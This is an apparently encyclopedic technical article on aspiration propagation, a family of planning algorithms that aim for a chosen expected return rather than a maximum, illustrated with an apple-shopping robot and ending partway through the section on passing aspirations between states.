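# Aspiration propagation: planning and learning algorithms that hit a target expected return

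## The goal of an expected return equal to a chosen number

Aspiration propagation is a family of algorithms for agents that make a sequence of decisions in an uncertain environment. Most algorithms for such agents, whether they plan with a model or learn from experience, try to maximize the average of some total, such as points in a game or money earned. With aspiration propagation, the user instead chooses a number, the aspiration, and the agent must act so that the total equals that number on average. The method is named for how the agent carries the aspiration from each situation to the next, adjusting it along the way. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and a changing group of collaborators have worked on the method since 2023, mostly under the project name SatisfIA.

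### States, policies and returns

The setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An episode starts in a fixed initial state and ends when the agent reaches a terminal one. The 2024 post that sets out the basic algorithm, *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, also assumes finitely many states and no cycles, so the agent never returns to a state it has left. The agent can still be in the same place at different times, because a state can include the time, so being at home at nine o'clock and being at home at ten count as two states. The agent plans with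 a world model, its own description of the transition probabilities and the amounts to expect, which the basic theory assumes is correct.

The post illustrates this with a household robot that shops for apples. From home, the robot can walk to the market, which always succeeds; take public transport, which reaches the market in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the robot home empty-handed; or stay home all day. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples, then goes home, and the episode ends.

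Each step yields some number of apples, often zero, and the return is the sum over the episode. The SatisfIA texts call the amount at one step the Delta and the sum the Total, instead of the usual reward and return. The arithmetic is the same, but the method doesn't assume that a larger sum is better.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy names one action for each state, and a randomized policy gives each action a probability, so the robot might toss a coin at the market to decide whether to buy one pack or two. A policy can also use memory, which would let the robot buy one pack if it walked and two if it came by bus. Both arrivals lead to the same state, so a policy without memory has to treat them alike. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, include memory in their definition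 of a policy because the agent must remember its current aspiration. They point out that for every policy with memory there is one without it that has the same expected return, so memory does not widen the range of averages an agent can achieve, though it can change how far the returns of single episodes scatter around the average.

The expected return is the average over all the courses an episode can take, each weighted by its probability. Two functions keep track of it. The state value V(s) is the expected remaining return from state s onwards under a given policy π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected remaining return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π after that. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

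V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, and δ(s, a, s′) is the amount the agent expects to receive on the way from s to s′. The value of a state is the average value of its actions, and the value of an action is the average of the amount received now plus the value of the next state. Terminal states have value zero. Since there are no cycles, one can compute all the other values by working backwards from the terminal states, which is called backward induction.

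Under the policy "ride the bus, then toss a coin between one pack and two", the market is worth ½ · 3 + ½ · 6 = 4.5 apples. Riding the bus is worth ⅔ · 4.5 + ⅓ · 0 = 3 apples, so V(home) is also 3. Walking has an action value of 4.5, even though the policy never has the robot walk, because Q(home, walk) is the expected return if the robot walks from home and then follows the policy.

### Four goals for one shopping trip

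Suppose now that the household asks for 3 apples. In the basic version of aspiration propagation this means

E[return] = 3,

where E stands for the expected value. It is easy to confuse this with three other goals: getting as many apples as possible, getting at least 3 in expectation, and coming home with exactly 3 every time. The table sorts six policies by the goals they meet.

| Policy | Possible returns | Expected return | Goals it meets |
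|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, buy two packs | 6 | 6 | maximum; at least 3 |
| Bus, buy two packs | 0 or 6 | 4 | at least 3 |
| Walk, buy one pack | 3 | 3 | at least 3; 3 on average; 3 every time |
| Bus, toss a coin between one pack and two | 0, 3 or 6 | 3 | at least 3; 3 on average |
| Bus, buy one pack | 0 or 3 | 2 | none |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | none |

A satisficer's goal is "at least 3". The idea goes back to Herbert Simon. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Clément Dumas, 2023) describes his satisficing agent as one that searches through the alternatives until it finds one that returns more than its aspiration. Such an agent may well stop at 3 apples, but its goal has no upper limit, so a satisficer that buys 6, or that always maximizes, still meets it. An aspiration-based agent aims for an expected return of exactly 3, so an expected return of 6 misses its target just as 0 does.

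Readers most often confuse "on average" with "every time". An aspiration of 2.5 apples can't be met on a single trip, since apples come in packs of three, but the robot can meet it on average by walking and buying one pack with probability 5/6 and staying at home with probability 1/6. Chance in the environment can also make it impossible to hit the target every time. If the bus were the only way to the market, no policy could guarantee 3 apples on every trip, but the coin toss in the table would still give 3 in expectation. However, the goal doesn't limit how much the return varies. A robot that stays at home half the time and buys two packs the other half also meets an aspiration of 3, although it never gets exactly 3 apples.

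Whether hitting the target on average is good enough depends on the task. In the post's fuller version, the household eats 21 apples a week and likes to have about 5 in reserve, so each week it sets the aspiration to 21 + (5 − x), where x is the current stock. With 8 apples left, the aspiration is 18. Each week's aspiration corrects for any shortfall or surplus from the previous trip, so the stock stays around 26 after shopping and around 5 just before, provided the apples don't spoil. For a task that comes up only once, hitting the target on average is a much weaker guarantee. The post acknowledges that a real household would also want a small variance, and leaves this to later refinements.

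A target expected return can also express a target probability. If reaching an acceptable final state gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0, the expected return is the probability of reaching such a state, and the user can set the target to 0.9, for example.

Other projects share this goal. The post notes that it is implicit in Decision Transformer, a neural network that receives the desired return as part of its prompt and predicts an action to match. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) explicitly distinguishes the average return from the return of a single run for target-driven agents in general. Its error measure compares the requested return with the expected long-term return of the chosen action, leaving out chance variation in any one run.

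### Reasons to aim at a number

For many quantities, neither more nor less is always better. The basic-algorithm post mentions global mean temperature, a client's body mass and the horizontal position of the agent's right thumb. A diet assistant, for example, shouldn't make its client as light or as heavy as possible.

A maximizer could be rewarded for closeness to the target, for example with a penalty equal to the squared distance between return and target, but that is a different goal. With a target of 2.5 apples, walking and buying one pack every time gives the smallest expected penalty, even though it yields 3 apples on average. The agent would also still be a maximizer, and the SatisfIA group set out to avoid maximizing any function of the state of the world.

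Dumas started from another worry, that the return is a flawed proxy. His post concerns environments where the reward function stands in for what people care about, but the relation between the two is so unclear that maximizing the reward probably does not optimize what they care about. For example, the number of apples bought is a fair proxy for how well fed a household is up to a point, past which the apples rot and the money is gone. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Choosing a modest expected return helps only if modest returns go with acceptable outcomes and the agent reaches that average by moderate means. The goal alone does not ensure that the means are moderate.

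Aiming for a target also has a more practical advantage. Two of the six policies in the table have an expected return of exactly 3, and in a larger environment many policies will usually hit the target, whereas a maximizer has little or no choice of policy. SatisfIA's project page emphasizes that an agent can use this freedom to pick a policy that also does well on separate safety criteria.

Dima and colleagues add a reason that applies even to people who accept maximization. A complex task may need a hierarchy whose top level assigns subtasks, and a subtask is often an aspiration. For example, the person running a household may be maximizing something but still tell their robot to fetch about 18 apples.

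### Where the method comes from and where it stands

The work began as Dumas's two-month internship under Heitzig in Potsdam, in the final year of his bachelor's degree. Dumas modified standard learning algorithms so that they aimed for a chosen expected return, with mixed success. He described the work in an academic report, *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023), in August, and the forum post followed in October.

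In November 2023 Heitzig took the idea to AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers form research teams. In his call for collaborators, *SatisfIA*, he gave the example of telling a robot butler to make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within ten minutes and for at most a dollar, with at least 95% probability of success. This aspiration sets ranges for several quantities; the simplest kind sets a single number for a single quantity. The team grew to about 15 part-time volunteers. Because the early problems seemed to come more from the learning algorithms than from the aspirations, Heitzig switched to planning with a known world model. The group published its sequence of posts on that approach in April 2024, including the one with the apple-shopping robot. In August, Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver extended the method to several quantities and to sets of acceptable averages.

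The project's last publication appears to be a slightly corrected version of that paper, from February 2025. Heitzig now recruits for a project on "safety by empowerment". His two papers on it, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), use an objective function again. The agent softly maximizes a measure of people's ability to attain their goals, which means that it favours better actions without always taking the best. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026), from outside the group, also describes an agent that passes targets from state to state. The agent meets its targets for expected reward and cost exactly, but the purpose is to maximize reward under limits on cost.

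### The loop in outline

The agent enters each state with an aspiration for the return still to come. Each action's target is the closest value to this aspiration among the expected remaining returns the action still allows. The agent picks one action whose target is at or below the aspiration and one whose target is at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average target equal the aspiration. After taking the chosen action and observing the next state, it sets a new aspiration based on which returns are still possible from there. It chooses this aspiration so that the reward received plus the new aspiration, averaged over the possible next states, equals the chosen action's target. The agent then repeats the process.

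## Which targets can be reached

The loop relies on the range of expected returns that are still possible from each state and after each action. If the agent has a correct world model, it can compute these ranges before the episode starts. These ranges determine which targets a user can sensibly set.

### The lowest and highest expected returns

The agent finds the ends of each range by solving two ordinary optimization problems. It works out how much it could expect if it maximized the return from here on, and how little if it minimized it. For the maximizing policy, the Bellman equations become

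Q_max(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V_max(s′)]

V_max(s) = the largest Q_max(s, a) over all actions a

For the minimizing policy, V_min and Q_min follow the same equations with "smallest" in place of "largest". Both values are zero in terminal states, and backward induction gives the rest. The formula for Q_max can use the highest value of every possible next state at once because the agent sees which state it has reached before it acts again.

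The feasibility interval of a state runs from V_min(s) to V_max(s), and that of an action from Q_min(s, a) to Q_max(s, a). Computing these bounds takes little compute. Dima and colleagues say that the computation needed to prepare an episode grows linearly with the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. An agent without a model has to learn the bounds from experience.

The apple-shopping trip has three states: home, the market and the end of the day, which is terminal. The robot goes straight from home to the end of the day if it stays in or if the bus is late, which happens with probability 1/3. Once at the market, it can't leave without buying anything. Working backwards from the end of the day gives these bounds:

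| State or action | Lowest expected return | Highest expected return |
|---|---|---|
| End of the day | 0 | 0 |
| Market: buy one pack | 3 | 3 |
| Market: buy two packs | 6 | 6 |
| **Market** | 3 | 6 |
| Home: walk | 3 | 6 |
| Home: take the bus | ⅔ · 3 = 2 | ⅔ · 6 = 4 |
| Home: stay | 0 | 0 |
| **Home** | 0 | 6 |

The lower bound at home comes from staying and the upper bound from walking and buying two packs. The interval for home covers more than the intervals of its three actions combined, because none of them contains a number strictly between 0 and 2. The robot can still meet a household's target of 1 apple on average if it walks and buys one pack with probability 1/3 and stays at home with probability 2/3.

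### Every target in the interval is reachable

If the world model is correct, some policy has an expected return of E exactly when

V_min(s₀) ≤ E ≤ V_max(s₀),

where s₀ is the start state. The proof has two halves.

First, no policy can have an expected return outside the interval, even if it uses memory or randomization. Suppose a policy's expected return is at most V_max in every state that may come next. Then its expected return after an action a is at most Q_max(s, a), because it averages over those next states. Its expected return in s is an average over actions, so it is at most the largest Q_max(s, a), which is V_max(s). This upper bound holds in terminal states, where all returns are zero, so it holds in every state back to the start. The same argument works for the lower bound.

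Second, the agent can hit any target inside the interval by tossing one weighted coin at the start. Let

p = (E − V_min(s₀)) / (V_max(s₀) − V_min(s₀)).

The agent follows the maximizing policy for the whole episode with probability p, and the minimizing one with probability 1 − p. Its expected return is p · V_max(s₀) + (1 − p) · V_min(s₀), which equals E. If the two bounds coincide, every policy has the same expected return, so the agent doesn't need to randomize. For a target of 2.5 apples, p is 2.5/6 = 5/12, so the robot walks and buys two packs with probability 5/12 and stays at home with probability 7/12.

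This solution is older than the SatisfIA project. *Playing Stochastic Games Precisely* (Chen, Forejt et al., 2012) mentions it in passing and notes that the agent needs only one bit of memory, to remember the result of the coin toss. One of the paper's examples is a gambling machine whose expected payout should exactly equal the legal minimum, since a higher payout costs the house money and a lower one is illegal.

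Chen and colleagues mainly study the harder case in which an opponent controls some of the moves and tries to make the average miss the target. A single toss at the start no longer works, because the opponent can respond to a fixed strategy with deliberately poor moves that shift the average away from the target. For games that are certain to end, and in which the controller never loses the ability to guarantee an exact value, they instead toss again after each of the opponent's moves, with probabilities that preserve the value promised so far. The lemma above doesn't need this change because a Markov decision process has fixed transition probabilities and no opponent.

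### An ice age or a runaway greenhouse

The coin toss shows which targets can be reached, but the SatisfIA group considers it a catastrophic way to reach them. Their example is an agent that has to restore the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state, with global mean temperature as the target quantity. Such an agent might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probability chosen so that the expected temperature is exactly right. Both outcomes would be far from what people wanted.

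Tossing a coin between two policies looks harmless in the apple example only because the robot can do so little. At worst, the day ends with no apples or with six. Giving an agent more options can widen its feasibility interval but not narrow it, so the two policies tend to become more extreme as the agent becomes more capable. An acceptable method therefore has to hit the same average without tossing a coin between them.

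### A fixed probability at every step

Alternatively, the agent can randomize in every state, taking the action with the largest Q_max with probability q and the action with the smallest Q_min with probability 1 − q, with the same q throughout the episode. This policy minimizes the expected return at q = 0 and maximizes it at q = 1. The expected return changes continuously with q, so by the intermediate value theorem some q gives exactly the target.

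In the shopping example, the robot walks with probability q and, if it gets to the market, buys two packs with probability q. The market is then worth 3 + 3q apples and the whole trip q · (3 + 3q). Setting this equal to 2.5 gives

3q² + 3q = 2.5, so q ≈ 0.541.

The robot brings home 6 apples with probability 0.29, 3 with probability 0.25 and none with probability 0.46.

For a known finite model, bisection finds the right q, although the SatisfIA group thought it unclear how to compute it in practice. The agent tries q = 0.5 and finds an expected return of 2.25, which is too low. It then tries 0.75 and gets about 3.94, which is too high, so it tries 0.625, and continues halving the interval between a value that falls short and one that overshoots. Each trial takes one pass of backward induction, and twenty trials determine q to within a millionth. In some environments the expected return rises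 and falls several times as q grows, so more than one q gives the target return, but bisection still finds one of them.

The more serious drawback is that every action is still one that a maximizer or a minimizer would take. A climate agent of this kind would alternate between heating and cooling the planet as hard as it could. Over a long episode the highs and lows may well cancel out, so that the return is rarely extreme. The SatisfIA group also suspects that such an agent would be less predictable than one that tosses a coin once and then sticks to the result. Because q depends on the target, each new target also needs a new search.

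### A linear program over frequencies

A third exact solution comes from work on constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximizes one expected total while keeping others within limits. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Eitan Altman showed in 1999 that this problem becomes a linear program (a linear function optimized under linear constraints) when the unknowns are frequencies instead of action probabilities. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) write out this program for episodes of fixed length in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*. Replacing their upper limit on an expected total with an equality turns the limit into a target.

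Let x(s, a) be the probability that, at some point in the episode, the agent is in state s and takes action a. For a target of 2.5 apples, the conditions are:

x(home, walk) + x(home, bus) + x(home, stay) = 1

x(market, one) + x(market, two) = x(home, walk) + ⅔ · x(home, bus)

3 · x(market, one) + 6 · x(market, two) = 2.5

and no x may be negative. The first line says that every episode starts at home. The second says that the robot acts at the market exactly as often as it arrives there, and the third is the target. The agent recovers its policy by division: in state s it takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b.

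There are five unknowns and three equations, so the solutions form a flat figure, here a pentagon. Its corners are the following policies.

| At home | At the market |
|---|---|
| Walk with probability 5/6, otherwise stay | One pack |
| Walk with probability 5/12, otherwise stay | Two packs |
| Bus with probability 5/8, otherwise stay | Two packs |
| Walk or take the bus with probability 1/2 each | One pack |
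| Bus | One pack with probability 3/4, two with probability 1/4 |

Every policy that yields 2.5 apples on average, including the one with q ≈ 0.541, has frequencies that are a weighted average of these five. The second row is the coin toss from the lemma. Each corner randomizes in only one state. The lecture chapter *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) explains that the corners of the unconstrained problem are the deterministic policies, and that a constraint cuts through the region they span, so the best policy usually has to randomize. One extra constraint requires at most one extra nonzero frequency, so at most one state needs randomization, between two actions.

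Of the three solutions, the linear program is the hardest to dismiss. It lets the agent choose any point of the pentagon, so it doesn't force the agent into extreme actions. It can also find the exact policy that is best by a second criterion, if that criterion is an expected sum over the steps. For example, if the household wants 2.5 apples with as little walking as possible, the program returns a policy in which the robot never walks. Stepwise propagation doesn't guarantee the best policy by any such criterion.

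However, the agent has to solve for the whole model at once, with one unknown for each state-action pair, and the answer holds only for the target and the start it was computed for. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe this dependence on the start as a significant challenge for constrained MDPs in general: a policy that is optimal for one distribution of starting states may not be optimal for another, and solving again during deployment can take too much computation. The program also doesn't specify an action in states that the chosen policy never visits, because all their frequencies are zero. This does no harm while the model is right, but if the model is wrong and the agent reaches such a state, the policy gives it no action to take.

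The feasibility intervals don't depend on the target or the starting state. The agent computes them once, for all states, and can reuse them when the target changes, such as when a household wants 18 apples this week and 21 the next. In Dima and colleagues' scheme, the additional computation at each step grows linearly with the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. The agent also doesn't have to choose its later actions in advance, so it can apply any criteria when it reaches a state.

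Dropping maximization makes this possible. Kalagarla and colleagues point out that backward induction does not find the optimal policy under constraints, so they use linear programming. An agent that only has to hit a target needs just the two unconstrained optimizations, and backward induction can solve both.

### Why the agent has to randomize

All three solutions involve chance, which raises the question of whether the agent could do without it. McMahan (2024) argues for deterministic policies in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, using the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. Deterministic policies are easier to predict and make it easier for several agents to coordinate.

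Without randomization, most targets cannot be reached. The shopping robot has only five possible expected returns under deterministic policies: 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 apples. With randomization, it can reach any expected return from 0 to 6. Dima and colleagues prove that, in general, the achievable expected values are exactly the weighted averages of those achieved by deterministic, memoryless policies, even for several quantities at once. For the same reason, *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* avoids assuming that a single action can attain every value in an interval.

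It can also be very hard to find out whether any deterministic policy hits a given target. One example is a chain of n steps with no randomness. At step i, the agent either adds a given whole number wᵢ to its return or adds nothing, then moves to step i + 1. A deterministic policy therefore picks some of the numbers, and its expected return is their sum. An algorithm that could always find a deterministic policy with an expected return of exactly E, or establish that there is none, would solve the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

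Subset sum is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. Such a method would give a polynomial-time solution to every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The difficulty comes from large numbers. If the numbers are small, the agent can keep a list of all the totals it has found to be possible so far.

None of the 16 possible selections from the numbers 14, 23, 35 and 41 adds up to a target of 50; the closest is 14 + 35 = 49. An agent that randomizes can average 50 by always taking 14 and 35 and taking 23 with probability 1/23, which adds 1 on average. This works for any list of positive numbers and any target up to their sum, and it requires no search. The agent adds numbers until the next one would overshoot, takes that one with the probability that makes up the difference, and skips the rest.

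*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) use similar chains to prove hardness for constrained MDPs. In these chains, taking an item adds both a reward and a cost. Choosing the items with the highest total reward within the cost limit is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard.

Planning for a target return can take much more computation when the agent may not randomize, as in McMahan's algorithm. The algorithm resembles aspiration propagation in that the agent carries a "value demand" from state to state. When the agent picks an action, it commits to a demand for each possible next state, so that the reward plus the average of these demands is at least the current demand. Without randomization, it has to search through combinations of demands, and a single update can be as hard as the knapsack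 problem. McMahan makes the running time polynomial by rounding the demands and accepting a nearly optimal policy.

Randomization makes the problem easy only because the target is an average. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that must get the same total in every episode. In their construction, half of all episodes end immediately with a total of 0. In the other half, the agent adds or subtracts a given number at each step of a chain. To get 0 every time, it has to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is again a form of subset sum. Randomizing doesn't help, because every sequence of choices the agent might make would have to total 0.

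## Choosing between an action above and an action below the target

Aspiration propagation also relies on chance, but the agent makes a new choice in every state instead of tossing one coin for the whole episode. On entering a state s, the agent has a state-aspiration E(s), the expected return it aims for from there to the end of the episode. In the start state, this is the user's target.

### Clipping the target to each action

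The action-aspiration E(s, a) is the expected remaining return that the agent will aim for if it takes action a. To find it, the agent clips the state-aspiration to the action's feasibility interval, which means moving it to the nearest point of the interval:

E(s, a) = Q_min(s, a) if E(s) is below Q_min(s, a)

E(s, a) = Q_max(s, a) if E(s) is above Q_max(s, a)

E(s, a) = E(s) otherwise

For the shopping robot at home, four different targets give these action-aspirations:

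| Target | Walk, interval [3, 6] | Bus, interval [2, 4] | Stay, interval [0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The agent now needs a bracketing pair of actions, made up of a lower action a⁻ whose action-aspiration is at or below the state-aspiration and an upper action a⁺ whose action-aspiration is at or above it. At a target of 1, staying at home is the only possible lower action, and either walking or taking the bus can be the upper one.

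### Why a bracketing pair always exists

Clipping raises the target only if the target lies below the action's interval. An action can therefore be the lower action exactly when Q_min(s, a) ≤ E(s). Similarly, it can be the upper action exactly when Q_max(s, a) ≥ E(s).

If the state-aspiration is feasible, so that V_min(s) ≤ E(s) ≤ V_max(s), there is always a lower and an upper action to choose between. V_min(s) is the smallest Q_min(s, a) over all actions, so some action has Q_min(s, a) = V_min(s) ≤ E(s) and can be the lower one. Likewise, some action has Q_max(s, a) = V_max(s) ≥ E(s) and can be the upper one. If these are the same action, its interval contains the target and the agent can take it.

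The target must be feasible. If the household asked for 7 apples, the action-aspirations would be 6, 4 and 0, so the robot would have no upper action.

With one quantity, an action can miss the target in two directions, above and below. With several quantities, such as apples and money, the target is a point in a space with d dimensions, and an action can miss it in more than two directions. Dima and colleagues have the agent pick a candidate action in each of d + 1 directions, one for each corner of a region that surrounds the target. They prove that some weighted average of the candidates' action-aspirations always meets the target, because deviations towards the corners can cancel out.

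### The mixing probability

The agent takes the upper action with probability

p = (E(s) − E(s, a⁻)) / (E(s, a⁺) − E(s, a⁻))

and the lower one with probability 1 − p. This is the relative position of the target between the two action-aspirations, and it makes their average come out right:

(1 − p) · E(s, a⁻) + p · E(s, a⁺) = E(s).

If the two action-aspirations are equal, both equal the target and the fraction is 0/0. Any probability then works, and the SatisfIA group sets p to 1/2.

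Suppose the household wants 2.5 apples and the robot picks staying at home as its lower action and walking as its upper one. These actions have action-aspirations of 0 and 3, so the robot walks with probability p = 2.5/3 = 5/6 and otherwise stays at home.

If it picks the bus as the upper action instead, the action-aspirations are 0 and 2.5, so p = 2.5/2.5 = 1 and the robot is certain to take the bus. If the bus is the lower action and walking is the upper one, then p = 0 and the robot again takes the bus.

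For a target of 3.5, walking and the bus both have an action-aspiration of 3.5. If the robot picks these two, it tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If it pairs either one with staying at home, p is 1, so it never stays.

How much the draw matters thus depends on how many of the two intervals contain the target:

- **Neither.** The agent has to randomize, with a p strictly between 0 and 1.
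- **One.** The agent takes that action for certain, and the other has no influence on what it does.
- **Both.** Either action will do, so the agent can choose between them however it likes.

Early in an episode, the agent can often find an action whose interval contains the target, since later actions can still compensate for low or high early returns. The intervals shrink near the end. At the market, where only one purchase is left, they are the single points 3 and 6, so the robot must randomize to hit any target in between.

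### What a clipped action commits the agent to

If the agent takes an action whose interval lies entirely below the target, it must maximize for the rest of the episode. The action-aspiration is then Q_max(s, a), which is the average return if the agent gets the maximum from every possible next state. If the agent aimed lower in one of these states, it could not make up for the loss in another, because it can't expect more than the maximum there. The same argument applies to every later state. If the action's interval lies entirely above the target, the agent must likewise minimize for the rest of the episode.

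The agent thus maximizes after the action that falls short and minimizes after the one that overshoots. In the stay/walk pair for 2.5 apples, walking overshoots, so a robot that walks must buy one pack. The opposite case arises if a delivery service that always brings six apples replaces walking. For a target of 5, the action-aspirations are then 4 for the bus and 6 for the delivery, so p is 1/2. If the robot draws the bus, it must buy two packs whenever it reaches the market, because 4 apples is the most it can expect from a bus trip.

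The commitment also applies when the target is exactly at one end of the interval. For a target of 3 apples, the robot can walk without any clipping, but if it walks, it still has to buy one pack.

This does little harm on a shopping trip with one purchase to go, but in a long episode, a clipped action near the start would make the agent maximize or minimize for nearly all of it, which the method is meant to avoid. The basic algorithm allows this because the agent can pick two actions whose intervals both exclude the target, even when a third action's interval contains it. In some states, no action's interval contains the target. One remedy is to compute the intervals from two more moderate reference policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones. A clipped action then commits the agent to one of those policies, but the user can only ask for targets between their two expected returns.

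### Rescaling instead of clipping

The agent could avoid these commitments by rescaling the target instead of clipping it. It would find the relative position of the target in the state's interval,

r = (E(s) − V_min(s)) / (V_max(s) − V_min(s)),

and aim for the same relative position in each action's interval:

E(s, a) = Q_min(s, a) + r · (Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)).

A bracketing pair still exists, and the formula for p stays the same. Because the agent also preserves its relative position r when it moves to the next state, r would stay constant throughout the episode. An agent that starts in the middle of its range would stay in the middle, so it would never reach a point after which it has to maximize or minimize.

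The drawback is that the return varies more, even in very simple environments. Suppose an agent can buy either no apple or one apple on each of two days, and its target is one apple in total. On the first day, the state's interval is [0, 2], the interval for buying nothing is [0, 1], and the interval for buying an apple is [1, 2]. The target is in the middle of the state's interval, so rescaling gives the two actions aspirations of 0.5 and 1.5, and the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Either way, it starts the second day with an aspiration of 0.5 and tosses the coin again. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

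With clipping, both actions get an action-aspiration of 1 on the first day. If the agent buys an apple, it aims for 0 on the second day and buys nothing. If it buys nothing on the first day, it aims for 1 on the second and buys an apple, so it gets exactly one apple either way.

The difference grows with the length of the episode. Over 100 days with a target of 50 apples, the rescaling agent tosses a fair coin every day, and its total has a standard deviation of 5. The clipping agent always gets exactly 50. It can take either action while both still allow it to hit the target, and once only one does, it takes that one.

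Rescaling also removes useful options from the shopping trip. A target of 2.5 is at relative position 5/12, which gives action-aspirations of 4.25 for walking, about 2.83 for the bus and 0 for staying. None of these equals 2.5 and only staying is below it, so the robot has to stay at home some of the time. If it mixes staying and walking, it gets 0, 3 or 6 apples with probabilities of about 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25. With clipping, the same pair gives 0 apples with probability 1/6 and 3 with probability 5/6. The SatisfIA group chose clipping for this reason, although they expected rescaling to do more to prevent extreme actions.

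### A free choice or the nearest values

The basic algorithm lets the agent pick any pair of actions that brackets the target. Dumas had used a stricter rule in his learning agents. These agents compare the target with one estimated value per action, even when they also learn bounds. If some action's value equals the target, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it mixes the action with the smallest value above the target and the one with the largest value below it. If all the values lie on the same side of the target, it takes the action with the closest value. An agent with correct bounds and a feasible target never needs this last rule, but a learning agent may, because its estimates can be far off.

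If the shopping robot applied the nearest-value rule to its clipped action-aspirations, it would always pair staying with taking the bus for a target of 1, and always take the bus for a target of 2.5. The rule keeps both action-aspirations as close to the target as possible, so the draw between them adds little variation. But each action-aspiration is an average, and the returns that produce it can vary widely. To average 2.5 apples by bus, the robot sometimes has to buy two packs, because buying one pack every time would average only 2. It may therefore come home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, whereas the stay/walk pair, which the rule excludes, never gives it more than 3.

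The rule also leaves no room for other considerations, except when there are ties. For example, a household that would rather not have its robot on the bus can't express that preference. By the end of his internship, Dumas had sketched an algorithm without the rule. Its agent may use any probabilities over its actions that meet the target on average, and it chooses among them by additional safety criteria.

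Being free to choose the pair of actions doesn't guarantee moderation either, because moderation depends on the criteria for choosing them. The existence proof uses an action that a minimizer would take and one that a maximizer would take, and these always form a bracketing pair. An agent that chose this pair in every state would take only extreme actions, just like the agent that randomizes with a fixed probability at every step.

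In the version by Dima and colleagues, the agent can favour any action, even one far from the target. It first picks an action freely from the whole set, then picks a candidate on each side of the target, and gives the free choice the highest probability that still meets the target in expectation. With a single quantity, this means mixing the free choice with one "counteracting" action on the other side of the target. For example, if the target is 1 apple, the robot's free choice is to stay at home, and its upper candidate is walking, it stays with probability 2/3 and walks with probability 1/3. If the upper candidate were the bus, it would stay with probability 1/2.

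### Why the agent scores actions one at a time

In the basic algorithm, the agent clips the target to each action's interval without looking at the other actions, and it picks its two candidates independently. The SatisfIA group wants any variant to work this way, to limit computation. With 1,000 actions, 500 on each side of the target, scoring them separately takes 1,000 evaluations, but scoring every pair takes 250,000. Scoring every subset is infeasible because there are 2^1,000 of them.

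The drawback is that the agent can't judge how well two actions go together. For instance, it may pick two actions that are each harmless but lead to very different situations, which makes its behavior harder for people to predict. With only a few dozen actions, an agent could easily check all the pairs. With many more, it could pick one action first and then score only the possible partners for it, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of actions.

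The amount of computation rises again if a criterion depends on later actions, as the variance of the final return does. To evaluate such a criterion, the agent needs the probability of every action in each later state rather than one random draw. In the version with a free choice and two further candidates, 1,000 actions allow up to a billion combinations, each with its own mixing probabilities. In a supplement to their paper, Dima and colleagues avoid going through them all by averaging the action-aspirations of the possible candidates in each direction and then mixing the averages.

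Suppose the robot uses the shortcut with a target of 2.5 apples. The possible lower actions are staying at home and taking the bus, and the possible upper ones are walking and taking the bus. If the robot picks each with equal probability, the average action-aspirations are 1.25 for the lower actions and 2.75 for the upper ones, so p = 1.25/1.5 = 5/6. Overall, it walks with probability 5/12, takes the bus with probability 1/2 and stays at home with probability 1/12. The expected return is still 2.5, but the robot takes the bus less often than if it had drawn a pair first and then computed p for that pair. Three of the four possible pairs include the bus, and each of those leads to a certain bus ride, so it would then take the bus with probability 3/4.

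## Passing the target on to the next state

After the agent takes action a and reaches state s′, it needs a new state-aspiration E(s′) to choose its next action. Dumas imposes two requirements on any rule that sets E(s′).

The first is consistency. The amount received plus the next aspiration must average out to the action-aspiration:

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + E(s′)] = E(s, a)

The second is feasibility. Each next aspiration must lie in the feasibility interval of its state:

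V_min(s′) ≤ E(s′) ≤ V_max(s′)

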